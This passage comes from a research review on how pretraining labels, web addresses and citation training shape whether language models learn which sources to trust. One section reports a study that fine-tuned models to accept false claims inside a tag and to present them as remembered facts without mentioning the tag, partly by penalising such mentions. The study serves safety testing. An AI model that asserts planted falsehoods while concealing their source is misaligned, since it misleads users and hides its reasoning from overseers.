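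A third possibility is that the model doesn't know the fact. Giving the model an expert role can't supply a point of law it never learned, and many MMLU questions depend on facts like this. If models learn which sources are worth remembering, the important selection happens before anyone writes a prompt. The co-occurrence hypothesis gives no reason to expect a gain either, because "You are an expert" makes no factual claim that the model could check.

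The persona hypothesis could also still be true if a prompt that claims expertise is weak evidence that accurate text will follow. Web pages that announce their author's expertise include many supplement advertisements, and few real physicians begin an article by saying they are medical experts. A model that had learned this should give such claims little weight.

If unreliable roles lower accuracy but expert roles don't raise it, that would fit the idea that instruction training has already made a truthful persona the model's default. The TruthfulQA rerun on text-davinci-002 shows roughly this pattern, and the education results point weakly the same way. But the pattern would also appear if the model's default errors came from missing knowledge, because a role can stop the model from giving a fact it knows but can't supply one it never learned. To separate the two explanations, researchers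 would need questions that the model gets wrong by default but can answer correctly in some other way.

Instruction training also can't explain the original GPT-3 results, because that GPT-3 was a base model. It had plenty of room to improve, since fewer than a quarter of its answers were both true and informative under the default prompt. Yet the Professor Smith prompt did little except make its answers more cautious. Perhaps GPT-3 lacked many of the facts, or perhaps mentioning a professor was too weak a clue. Newer base models know far more and might respond differently, but the large studies of expert roles tested only models that had received further training.

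## What adding web addresses to training documents does

An instruction to answer according to Wikipedia can only work if the model connects that name with the text of Wikipedia's articles. Page addresses would help it make the connection, but standard pretraining leaves them out. Developers can add them back through metadata conditioning, which places information about a document, such as its web domain, before the text during training. Conditional inference places the same kind of information before a prompt when the model is in use. A model trained with this information doesn't need to guess the source from the style of the page, which should make it easier to learn how reliable each source is.

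### CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described an early version of the idea, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. Every training sequence began with a control code that named its collection, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Many web documents also began with their full address. The model learned the usual next-token probabilities with the code c added to the context:

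p(x | c) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

The model learned a lot from the addresses. Keskar and colleagues gave it a made-up CNN address for a story about a US president meeting the British prime minister, and changed only the year in the address. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

They also used the model in reverse, to rank the likely sources of a sentence. They gave every source the same prior probability, so by Bayes' rule the ranking depended only on the probability the model assigned to the sentence given each source. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The science forum was also in the top three for the claim that global warming is real.

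Keskar and colleagues state that CTRL does not distinguish true statements from false ones. It often attributed contradictory statements to the same source, because people tend to argue for and against a claim in the same places. So CTRL could tell sources apart, but its rankings don't show which sources are right.

### MeCo

Gao and colleagues used addresses to make pretraining more efficient. Their method is called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown, and it has two stages:

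1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The procedure calculates the loss on the document's tokens only, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents appear without addresses, so that the model also learns to handle ordinary text.

The cooldown is necessary for the model to perform well on prompts without addresses. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when the prompts had no address, compared with 55.7 for a model with standard training.

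In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. MeCo raised the average score from 55.7 to 56.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more, to reach the same average. However, the MeCo model was no better at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model.

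They ran each setting once, because pretraining is expensive. To estimate the noise, they ran the last tenth of standard training on three different sets of data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. But the three runs shared the first nine tenths of training, so completely separate runs might differ by more.

Although the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, the results for other model sizes and collections of web text make it unlikely that the addresses taught the model which sites to believe.

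| Parameters | Training text | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

At 1.6 billion parameters, MeCo did better on all three collections. At every other size it did worse, though only slightly for the largest model.

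Among the finished models, the one without a cooldown had the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, and the lowest average on the ten tests. The standard model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2 during training, while its average on all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. Amin found a similar pattern across small models, so a higher TruthfulQA score at this scale may only mean that a model has learned less.

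### Addresses in the prompt

For conditional inference, Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as a quiz site for general-knowledge questions. These addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8.

On TruthfulQA, adding the address of an imaginary fact-checking site to the prompt raised MeCo's score by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9. Training with addresses therefore gave MeCo no advantage in using this one. The standard model could have learned what such an address suggests from addresses in the text of web pages.

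They also compared two real sites, 4chan and the trivia site Fact Monster, using the MeCo model and prompts without any worked examples.

| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

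The largest gap between the sites is 7.3 points, on CommonsenseQA. Most of the gap comes from Fact Monster's address, which raised the score by 6.2 points, while 4chan's lowered it by 1.1. A trivia site has a lot of short questions with short answers, so its address may have helped by indicating the text's format. When the prompt already contained five worked examples, an invented quiz address raised the CommonsenseQA score by only 1.4 points. To separate the effect of format from that of reliability, researchers would need to compare Fact Monster with a site that has as many questions but often answers them wrongly.

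### Labels for kinds of source

A more recent method replaces addresses with descriptions. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) used a small language model to label each document with its source (such as academic, government or personal), its type of content, and how long its information is likely to stay valid. They then trained the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens, with these labels in front of the documents. The model's average score over ten tests rose from 52.4 to 53.5, while the same amount of standard training lowered it to 51.6.

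They then tested the new model on TruthfulQA with different labels in the prompt.

| Source | Content | Stability | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal posts on X | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.8 |
| 4chan | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.1 |
| Reddit | Discussion | Ephemeral | 35.4 |
| No label | No label | No label | 36.6 |
| Official documentation | Instructional | Long-term | 37.9 |
| Official FAQ | Instructional | Long-term | 40.4 |

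The scores are in the order we would expect from a model that learned which sources to trust, and Li and colleagues conclude that it learned how a source's characteristics relate to its reliability. But the labels for content and stability change along with the source, so a model that learned only that opinion pieces contain more popular myths than instructions do would produce much the same order.

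Format may also explain a good part of the result. The official FAQ beat the official documentation by 2.5 points, the same margin by which the documentation beat Reddit. There is no obvious reason an organisation's FAQ would be that much more accurate than its documentation, but an FAQ has the same question-and-answer format as TruthfulQA. A better test would keep "instructional" and "long-term" and change only the source.

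Removing the source label from training made very little difference when the prompt contained no labels. The average over ten tests fell from 53.48 to 53.43, and the TruthfulQA score fell from 36.6 to 36.3. Li and colleagues also retested the original MeCo model and got 36.3 on TruthfulQA, compared with the 38.5 that Gao and colleagues had reported, so the score depends quite heavily on details of the evaluation.

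### Choosing between local answers

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labels help a model choose between competing facts. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels before each article giving its web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census figures. They asked each question twice, with a different country's labels in the prompt each time. The model succeeded if it preferred the labelled country's answer to the other country's both times.

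The 3-billion-parameter model trained on labelled articles succeeded on 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the one trained on unlabelled articles. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. So the labels in training had a small effect, and most of the successes came from giving the country in the prompt. In a separate test of how well 1-billion-parameter models predicted news text, the web address alone gave almost all the benefit of the three labels together.

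Every competing answer in this experiment is correct in some place, so a model can succeed by learning that one agency belongs to Canada and another to India. This is simpler than learning that one website is generally wrong. The experiment still shows that a model can associate a fact with the kind of source it came from, which it would need to do before it could favour one source's facts over another's.

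### Random strings instead of addresses

Gao and colleagues also replaced each web domain with its own random string, so that every page from one site began with the same string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses.

This is the most informative result in the paper. With real addresses, the model could have used a site's reputation, because other pages discuss Wikipedia and 4chan by name. But no page discusses a random string, and the string doesn't show whether a site belongs to a university or a government. The gain in training therefore doesn't depend on the name having a meaning, and it seems to come from marking which documents belong together.

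Documents can be grouped by subject instead of source. When a language model gave each document a short description, such as "technology leader biography", the average score was 56.6. Very broad groups worked less well. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2. Keeping the addresses of the most common 2% of sites, which supply 65% of the documents, and marking the rest "unknown" gave 56.3.

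The model could still have learned how reliable each group was. A random string has no meaning at the start of training, but it comes before every page from its site. If those pages keep contradicting most other pages on a subject, the model can learn to expect contradictions after that string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random tags, and their model still learned to internalise more from definitions with one tag than with another.

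Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to documents from useful sources, much as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed for their marker on useful documents. Or it may only become better at organising what it learns, without learning which groups of documents are good. The results with random strings fit both explanations. The results with topic descriptions slightly favour the second, because most descriptions of a page's subject contain little information about its accuracy, although some, such as "gaming forum", give a clue to the source.

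Even if the model learned how accurate large sites are, it would have trouble with small ones. Outside the most common 2%, sites typically supply 100 documents or fewer, often too few to show how accurate a site is across several subjects. Real addresses could help because a model might treat an unfamiliar government site like the government sites it already knows, which it couldn't do with random strings.

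Random strings could also help separate the effect of a site's reputation from that of its accuracy, which the studies of news outlets could not do. Researchers could take a model trained with these strings and find two sites that cover the same subjects in a similar style but differ in accuracy. They would then put each site's string before questions on a subject that neither site had covered. If the accurate site's string made true answers more likely, the model must have learned this from the sites' own pages. Gao and colleagues used only readable addresses in their prompts, so reputation could account for any effect of reliability in their results.

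### Why two studies disagreed about quality scores

Quality scores seem more like reliability labels than web addresses do, but two studies from overlapping teams appear to disagree about whether adding them to documents speeds up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025) found that only web addresses did, while *Beyond URLs* (November 2025) reported that quality scores did too.

Both studies trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A classifier had scored each page for educational value. The May study rounded this score to a whole number, which left only three labels because FineWeb-Edu had already discarded pages with a rounded score below 3. The November study multiplied the original score by ten and dropped the decimals, which gave labels from 25 to 50. It also compared two kinds of label for a page's topic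 and format, those chosen from a fixed list and those a language model wrote freely.

| Label used in training | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, about 26 levels | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

The conflict is therefore only apparent. The May study had tested a version of the quality score that gave the model almost no information.

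*Beyond URLs* concludes that labels need to be fine-grained. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because 26 levels of quality helped and 576 categories of topic and format didn't. Perhaps only very specific topic labels add to what the model already infers from the text. The differences are also small, and the standard model's score appears to come from a single run, whereas the scores for labels that beat it are averages over three.

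Adding both the address and the detailed quality score sped up early training, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels. If the two labels gave the model separate information about a page's quality, we would expect them to help more together than either does alone.

Part of the benefit of a full address is unrelated to the source, because the end of the address often contains the page's title, and the model can copy words from it when it predicts the text. The site's domain, the only part that identifies the publisher, gave an average of 47.2 on its own, compared with 46.9 for the rest of the address and 47.7 for the whole.

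A high quality score in the prompt also did little for accuracy. In the May study, putting the top score of 5 in the prompt raised the average of the model trained on three-level scores from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above the standard model. For the model trained on topics and formats, labels that matched the test raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5. As with Fact Monster and the FAQ, describing the kind of text to write helped more than rating the text as good.

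*Beyond URLs* also tested labels with no content. Each training sequence had a 90% chance of beginning with the same five new tokens, and the average still rose to 47.1. The model attended to these tokens differently in written samples of low, medium and high quality, and it attended much less to one of them in high-quality samples. It seems to have used the blank tokens to track quality without being given quality labels. But the pattern could reflect how polished a text sounds, and the study did not vary factual accuracy separately.

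### What a model may stop learning

Training with addresses could also make models worse at recognising a text's source when it isn't named. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, where they knew exactly what the labels meant.

A sentence in these languages starts as a single symbol. Over five steps, a program replaces each symbol with two or three others, producing a long sequence. Each step has two possible sets of replacement rules, so choosing one set at every step gives 2⁵, or 32, possible grammars. Each grammar represents a source. The researchers trained small models on sentences from all 32 grammars, with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In every case, at least half the training sentences had no labels.

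They then gave the models unlabeled sentence beginnings and checked whether the models completed them grammatically. The table shows the share of correct sentences for beginnings of different lengths.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
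| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given a five-token opening, a model trained without labels wrote a correct sentence 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. With longer openings, the fully labelled model performed about as well as the unlabelled one, but not clearly better. Models trained with partial labels did somewhat better than both when given 25 tokens.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula in which labels take the place of sources. When training supplies the label, the model mainly learns how each source writes and gets less training in inferring the source from the text. When the label is missing, the model has to rely on this weaker inference, but a long prompt contains enough clues for it to identify the source anyway.

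Probing results support this explanation. After five tokens, probes on the activations of models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance, while probes on the model trained without labels did much better. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

But the fall to zero probably exaggerates the damage. When tested without labels, all the models predicted the next token about equally well, even at the fifth position, where a model that couldn't guess the source should have done worse. The grammar check also accepted sentences that mixed rules from different grammars, so misidentifying the source would not by itself make a sentence wrong. And even the model trained without labels never completed a sentence correctly from a single token. The probes are better evidence than the completions are that labels weaken inference from short prompts.

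A model that gets worse at inferring sources doesn't always become less truthful. In the earlier example of the mixture formula, a headline in capitals lowered the probability of a true claim from 78% to 52.5% because it suggested an unreliable source. A model that had learned to depend on web addresses might ignore the capitals and stay at 78%. If the page were unreliable, that model would predict its text less well, but would also be less likely to continue it with a falsehood.

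Results on web text partly agree with the grammar experiments. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when prompts contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 when they contained none. MeCo's two-stage schedule showed no improvement over standard training with either kind of prompt, possibly because the study used different data and tests from those of Gao and colleagues.

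The probe results in *Beyond URLs* are more favourable. Researchers gave the models the first 100 tokens of articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, without addresses, and trained probes to identify the author. The probes did better on models trained with addresses than on the standard model. The models in the grammar experiments had recovered by about 100 tokens, so the two results are compatible. Repeating the author test with ten tokens would be useful, since many questions to a chatbot are not much longer.

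### Use in a large model

At least one company, the Chinese developer StepFun, has used source labels in training a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. Each training example began with a readable label giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

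For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the labels and the text. After that, the labels stayed in the training data but no longer counted towards the loss, on the assumption that the model had learned to use them. Gao and colleagues had left the labels out of the loss from the start, because predicting them slightly lowered performance in preliminary tests.

StepFun added labels to make training more efficient, and *Step 3.5 Flash* reports no comparison with a version trained without them. Such a comparison would be valuable because the controlled studies of addresses only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters. It could also test whether the labels change which of two conflicting sources the model's answers follow, which average scores on standard tests don't measure.

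## Training models to cite documents or heed reliability labels

A web address shows a model where a page came from, but the model still has to infer how accurate the page is, and it doesn't learn to cite the page. Some more explicit methods give each document an identifier and train the model to cite it. Others label text as good or bad, or train the model to accept claims that appear inside a particular tag.

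### Citing documents from memory

Chatbots that search the web can cite the pages in their prompts. Citing from memory is harder, because ordinary pretraining never requires a model to connect a fact with the document that stated it. To teach a model this connection, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, continued its pretraining on documents that contained identifiers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and follow each answer with the identifier of a supporting document.

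They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 artificial documents. Each document mixes facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied or work. Its identifier joins the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". No fact appears in more than one document. The fine-tuning questions covered only half the documents, so questions about the other half tested whether the model had linked facts to identifiers during pretraining.

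The model cited documents poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to produce it after a whole document, but a question supplies only a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those. A surname alone would narrow the choice only to roughly 500 documents, so matching letters can't explain this accuracy.

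With random eight-digit identifiers, the share of correct answers that also had a correct citation fell to 39.8%, but the model answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. The share of all questions with both a correct answer and a correct citation was therefore similar for the two kinds of identifier, about 42% with surnames and 38% with random digits.

Khalifa and colleagues also got reasonable citations with one identifier at the end of each document. They trained the model to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. The experiments relied on data augmentation, using three versions of every document with the sentences in different orders. When the researchers instead copied individual facts into other documents, answers improved but citations didn't.

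To check whether training made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, they tracked its perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity rose even without identifiers, because the artificial documents don't resemble ordinary writing. Repeated identifiers raised it most and made the training text about 80% longer. The recitation method raised it much less, though still more than training without identifiers. Putting an identifier at the start also led to very high perplexity and worse answers, perhaps because the model came to expect one before recalling anything. Gao and colleagues designed their cooldown to solve a similar problem with web addresses.

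### From artificial biographies to real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the same task with real text and larger models. Their collection of 390 million tokens came from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document's title served as its identifier.

Appending a document's title to its text, called passive indexing, helped little. Repeating the title after each fact didn't reliably help either, though it did with the artificial biographies. Real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several of its facts, so the same sentence may not have appeared next to the title in training.

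Their alternative, active indexing, adds 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic exercises. Some are questions about the contents of a named document, while others require an answer that draws on several documents and cites them. The table gives citation precision, the share of citations that are correct, for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1.

| Source of the questions | Qwen, no indexing | Qwen, passive indexing | Qwen, active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
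|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Common Crawl | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 isn't quite fair, because the researchers could restrict Qwen to titles in the collection but couldn't restrict GPT-4.1. Wikipedia is also a special case. Its titles usually name people or things, so a model can often guess the title from the answer.

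A separate test on the invented documents shows that a model can memorise documents' identifiers and still rarely cite the right document for its own answers. With passive indexing, more passes through the data raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the document behind its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy on the two tasks reached 95.2% and 54.2% respectively. Guessing from titles can't explain all of this improvement, because citation precision was still about 40% for questions where many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct one did.

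After active indexing, larger models cited better than smaller ones, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Few other studies have changed training in this way. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 25 studies of citing from memory, 18 of which tested models without modifying them. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) still describes citing data absorbed into a model's parameters as an open challenge.

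Silvello also distinguishes using a citation to verify a claim from using it to trace where the claim came from. In the artificial biographies, one citation serves both purposes because each fact has one source. A model trained on web text might learn a fact from a thousand forum posts and then cite an encyclopedia article that supports it. A reader could verify the answer but would be wrong about where the model learned it.

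### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, marked training text according to its content rather than its source. They scored each sentence with an automatic classifier and put a "good" marker before it if the score passed a threshold and a "bad" marker if not. The model learned to use these markers much as CTRL learned its control codes. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker so that it would produce the kind of text that had followed that marker in training.

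This is called conditional training. Unlike deleting bad text, it lets the model learn language and facts from that text. Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, and the conditionally trained model did slightly better on a reading test. Deleting the toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but conditional training offered the best balance between low toxicity and general ability.

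The method also worked for personal information, where it beat fine-tuning a finished model on similarly marked text. But toxicity kept rising as another model searched for prompts that would provoke it, even though it stayed well below the standard model's.

Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things people don't want models to imitate, but they scored text only for toxicity, personal information and code style. A marker for accuracy would be harder to produce. A classifier can usually detect an insult from its words, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is worded just like a true sentence, so the classifier would need to have learned the fact in training or look it up.

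With accuracy markers on individual sentences, the model might also not need to rank sources. It would associate the "good" marker with true statements from any site, including the occasional correct claim on a conspiracy page. This could improve its answers without teaching it anything about the sites. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on sentences or lines than on whole documents, which would be a practical reason to choose this design.

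The important test would be whether the "good" marker makes answers more accurate on a subject where none of the training text had markers. If it did, the model would have learned something general about accuracy, but if the marker helped only on marked subjects, the model might have learned only which claims usually follow it.

There seems to be no published pretraining experiment of this kind. *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (2024) describes earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues with control markers such as "entailed". These markers indicate whether a reply is faithful to a text given to the model, but that text may itself be wrong.

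### Asking for a level of accuracy

In the closest trial, *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies in which a requested percentage of the facts is correct. To make the training examples, they checked the facts in the model's own biographies against Wikipedia, then removed those in which the model had least confidence until the rest met the target percentage.

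The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met it.

| Target | No request | Request without training | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Asking the model for accuracy didn't help until it had been trained to understand the request. Even then, the requested percentage didn't control accuracy precisely. The trained model met the 90% target more often when asked for 100% than when asked for 90%, because a fully correct biography also meets the 90% target.

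The model learned to leave out facts it was unsure of, which is valuable but doesn't involve judging sources. If it had learned a false claim from an unreliable site and was confident in it, this training would do little to make it drop that claim.

### Facts inside a tag

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests more directly whether a model can learn to accept whatever carries a certain marker. For safety tests, the researchers wanted a single model that would treat any claim inside a tag as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tag containing a claim, usually a false one. For example, a tag containing the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared might precede a blog post mourning it.

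They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model used them without mentioning the tag or the prompt. For example, when the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a trained model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and presented the 1995 date as something it remembered.

The most useful results concern 50 false claims that the researchers chose from two public datasets because the original model rejected them. After training on 100 different facts, the model accepted these claims without citing the prompt about 16% of the time. After training on 4,000 facts, it did so about 60% of the time. For new facts from the researchers' own generator, the rate rose from about 54% to 76%.

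The gap between the two sets shrank from 0.38 to 0.16, which suggests that the smaller training set had partly taught the model to accept facts written in a familiar way. The researchers used 100 documents for each fact, so the larger set also meant more training. But in a separate experiment with 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 made little difference, so the variety of facts probably matters more than the amount of text.

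This is good evidence that a model can learn a general rule about a marker and apply it to claims it would otherwise reject. It's weaker evidence that a model can learn to treat a marker as a sign of truth, because most of the tagged facts were false. The tag was dependable because the document after it always agreed with it, so the model could have learned to assume the tagged claim for the rest of the text. The tag also contained the claim itself, whereas the random tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues affected which claims a model could recall later, when no tag was present.

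The result was much weaker in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the researchers' own facts, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never rose above 0.2. Most of the time, it openly followed the tag. Further training that penalised mentions of the tag raised this rate on the outside claims to between 0.74 and 1.00 in three smaller models, but the researchers acknowledge that this training may only teach a model to stop mentioning the tag.

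When the researchers trained the model on documents alone, it also often asserted false facts with no tag in the prompt. They therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one to the training data.

The experiment would be relevant to source reliability if researchers used two tags, one whose facts agree with the following document 95% of the time and another whose facts agree 60% of the time. A model that had learned how reliable each tag was should accept new facts from the first much more readily than from the second.

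### Naming a source and weighing it

Source-aware training counts a citation as correct if the document supports the answer, whether or not the document is true, so it would reward a model that accepts a conspiracy site's claims and cites the site accurately. Even a model that can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones may not use that distinction properly. OpenAI's o3, for example, preferred the *New York Times* to 4chan but repeated 4chan's claims when it had no other source.

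For a simple case, we can say exactly how much weight a source should get. If sources answer a yes-or-no question and make independent errors, a source that is right with probability r should change the log-odds of its answer by

weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

The natural log of the odds that a source is right is about 2.94 for a source that is right 95% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time. The better source should therefore outweigh seven of the weaker ones combined. A two-level marker can't express this difference if both sources fall on the same side of its threshold.

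Citations could still help people decide how much to trust a claim. A program could look up the reliability of each source a model cites and warn users about unreliable ones. But with citation precision of around 30%, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the program would usually check the wrong document.

### Who assigns the labels

Every method that explicitly labels reliability needs a person or program to decide what is reliable. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by training models to cite only sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. Gong and colleagues use Wikipedia to decide which facts are correct. Both choices are sensible, but the model inherits Wikipedia's errors and omissions.

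Errors in the labels matter most where the labeller shares a popular misconception. In the earlier example of the mixture formula, 78% of statements about a claim were true. If a labeller correctly judges 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, 97% of the statements it marks as good are true. But if the labeller believes the misconception, and so marks 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones as good, only 28% of the statements marked as good are true. A well-trained model would then be much less accurate on that question with the marker than without it.

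Labels can also measure something other than reliability. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) applied the quality filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, and its scores did not correspond to factuality. A model trained to treat high-scoring text as reliable would learn to favour the way a particular social class writes.

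Even a well-informed, impartial labeller would have trouble labelling ordinary prose. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that evaluators must first decide what a statement claims, and that a single sentence can make several claims. "The senator denied that the vaccine causes autism" may accurately report what the senator said, whatever the facts about the vaccine. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that a series of true statements can mislead by leaving things out, and warns that biased judges of truth could encourage models to flatter or deceive them.

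*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid rating most sources. The system would rewrite ordinary text as a record that someone claimed something, with details such as the author and date. It would state only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements as facts. The model would treat other claims about the world as hypotheses and assign them probabilities.

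A newspaper's report would therefore enter the training data as evidence of what the newspaper claimed, and the model would have to infer how much to believe it. The labeller would have fewer decisions to make, but someone would still have to decide which records count as direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.
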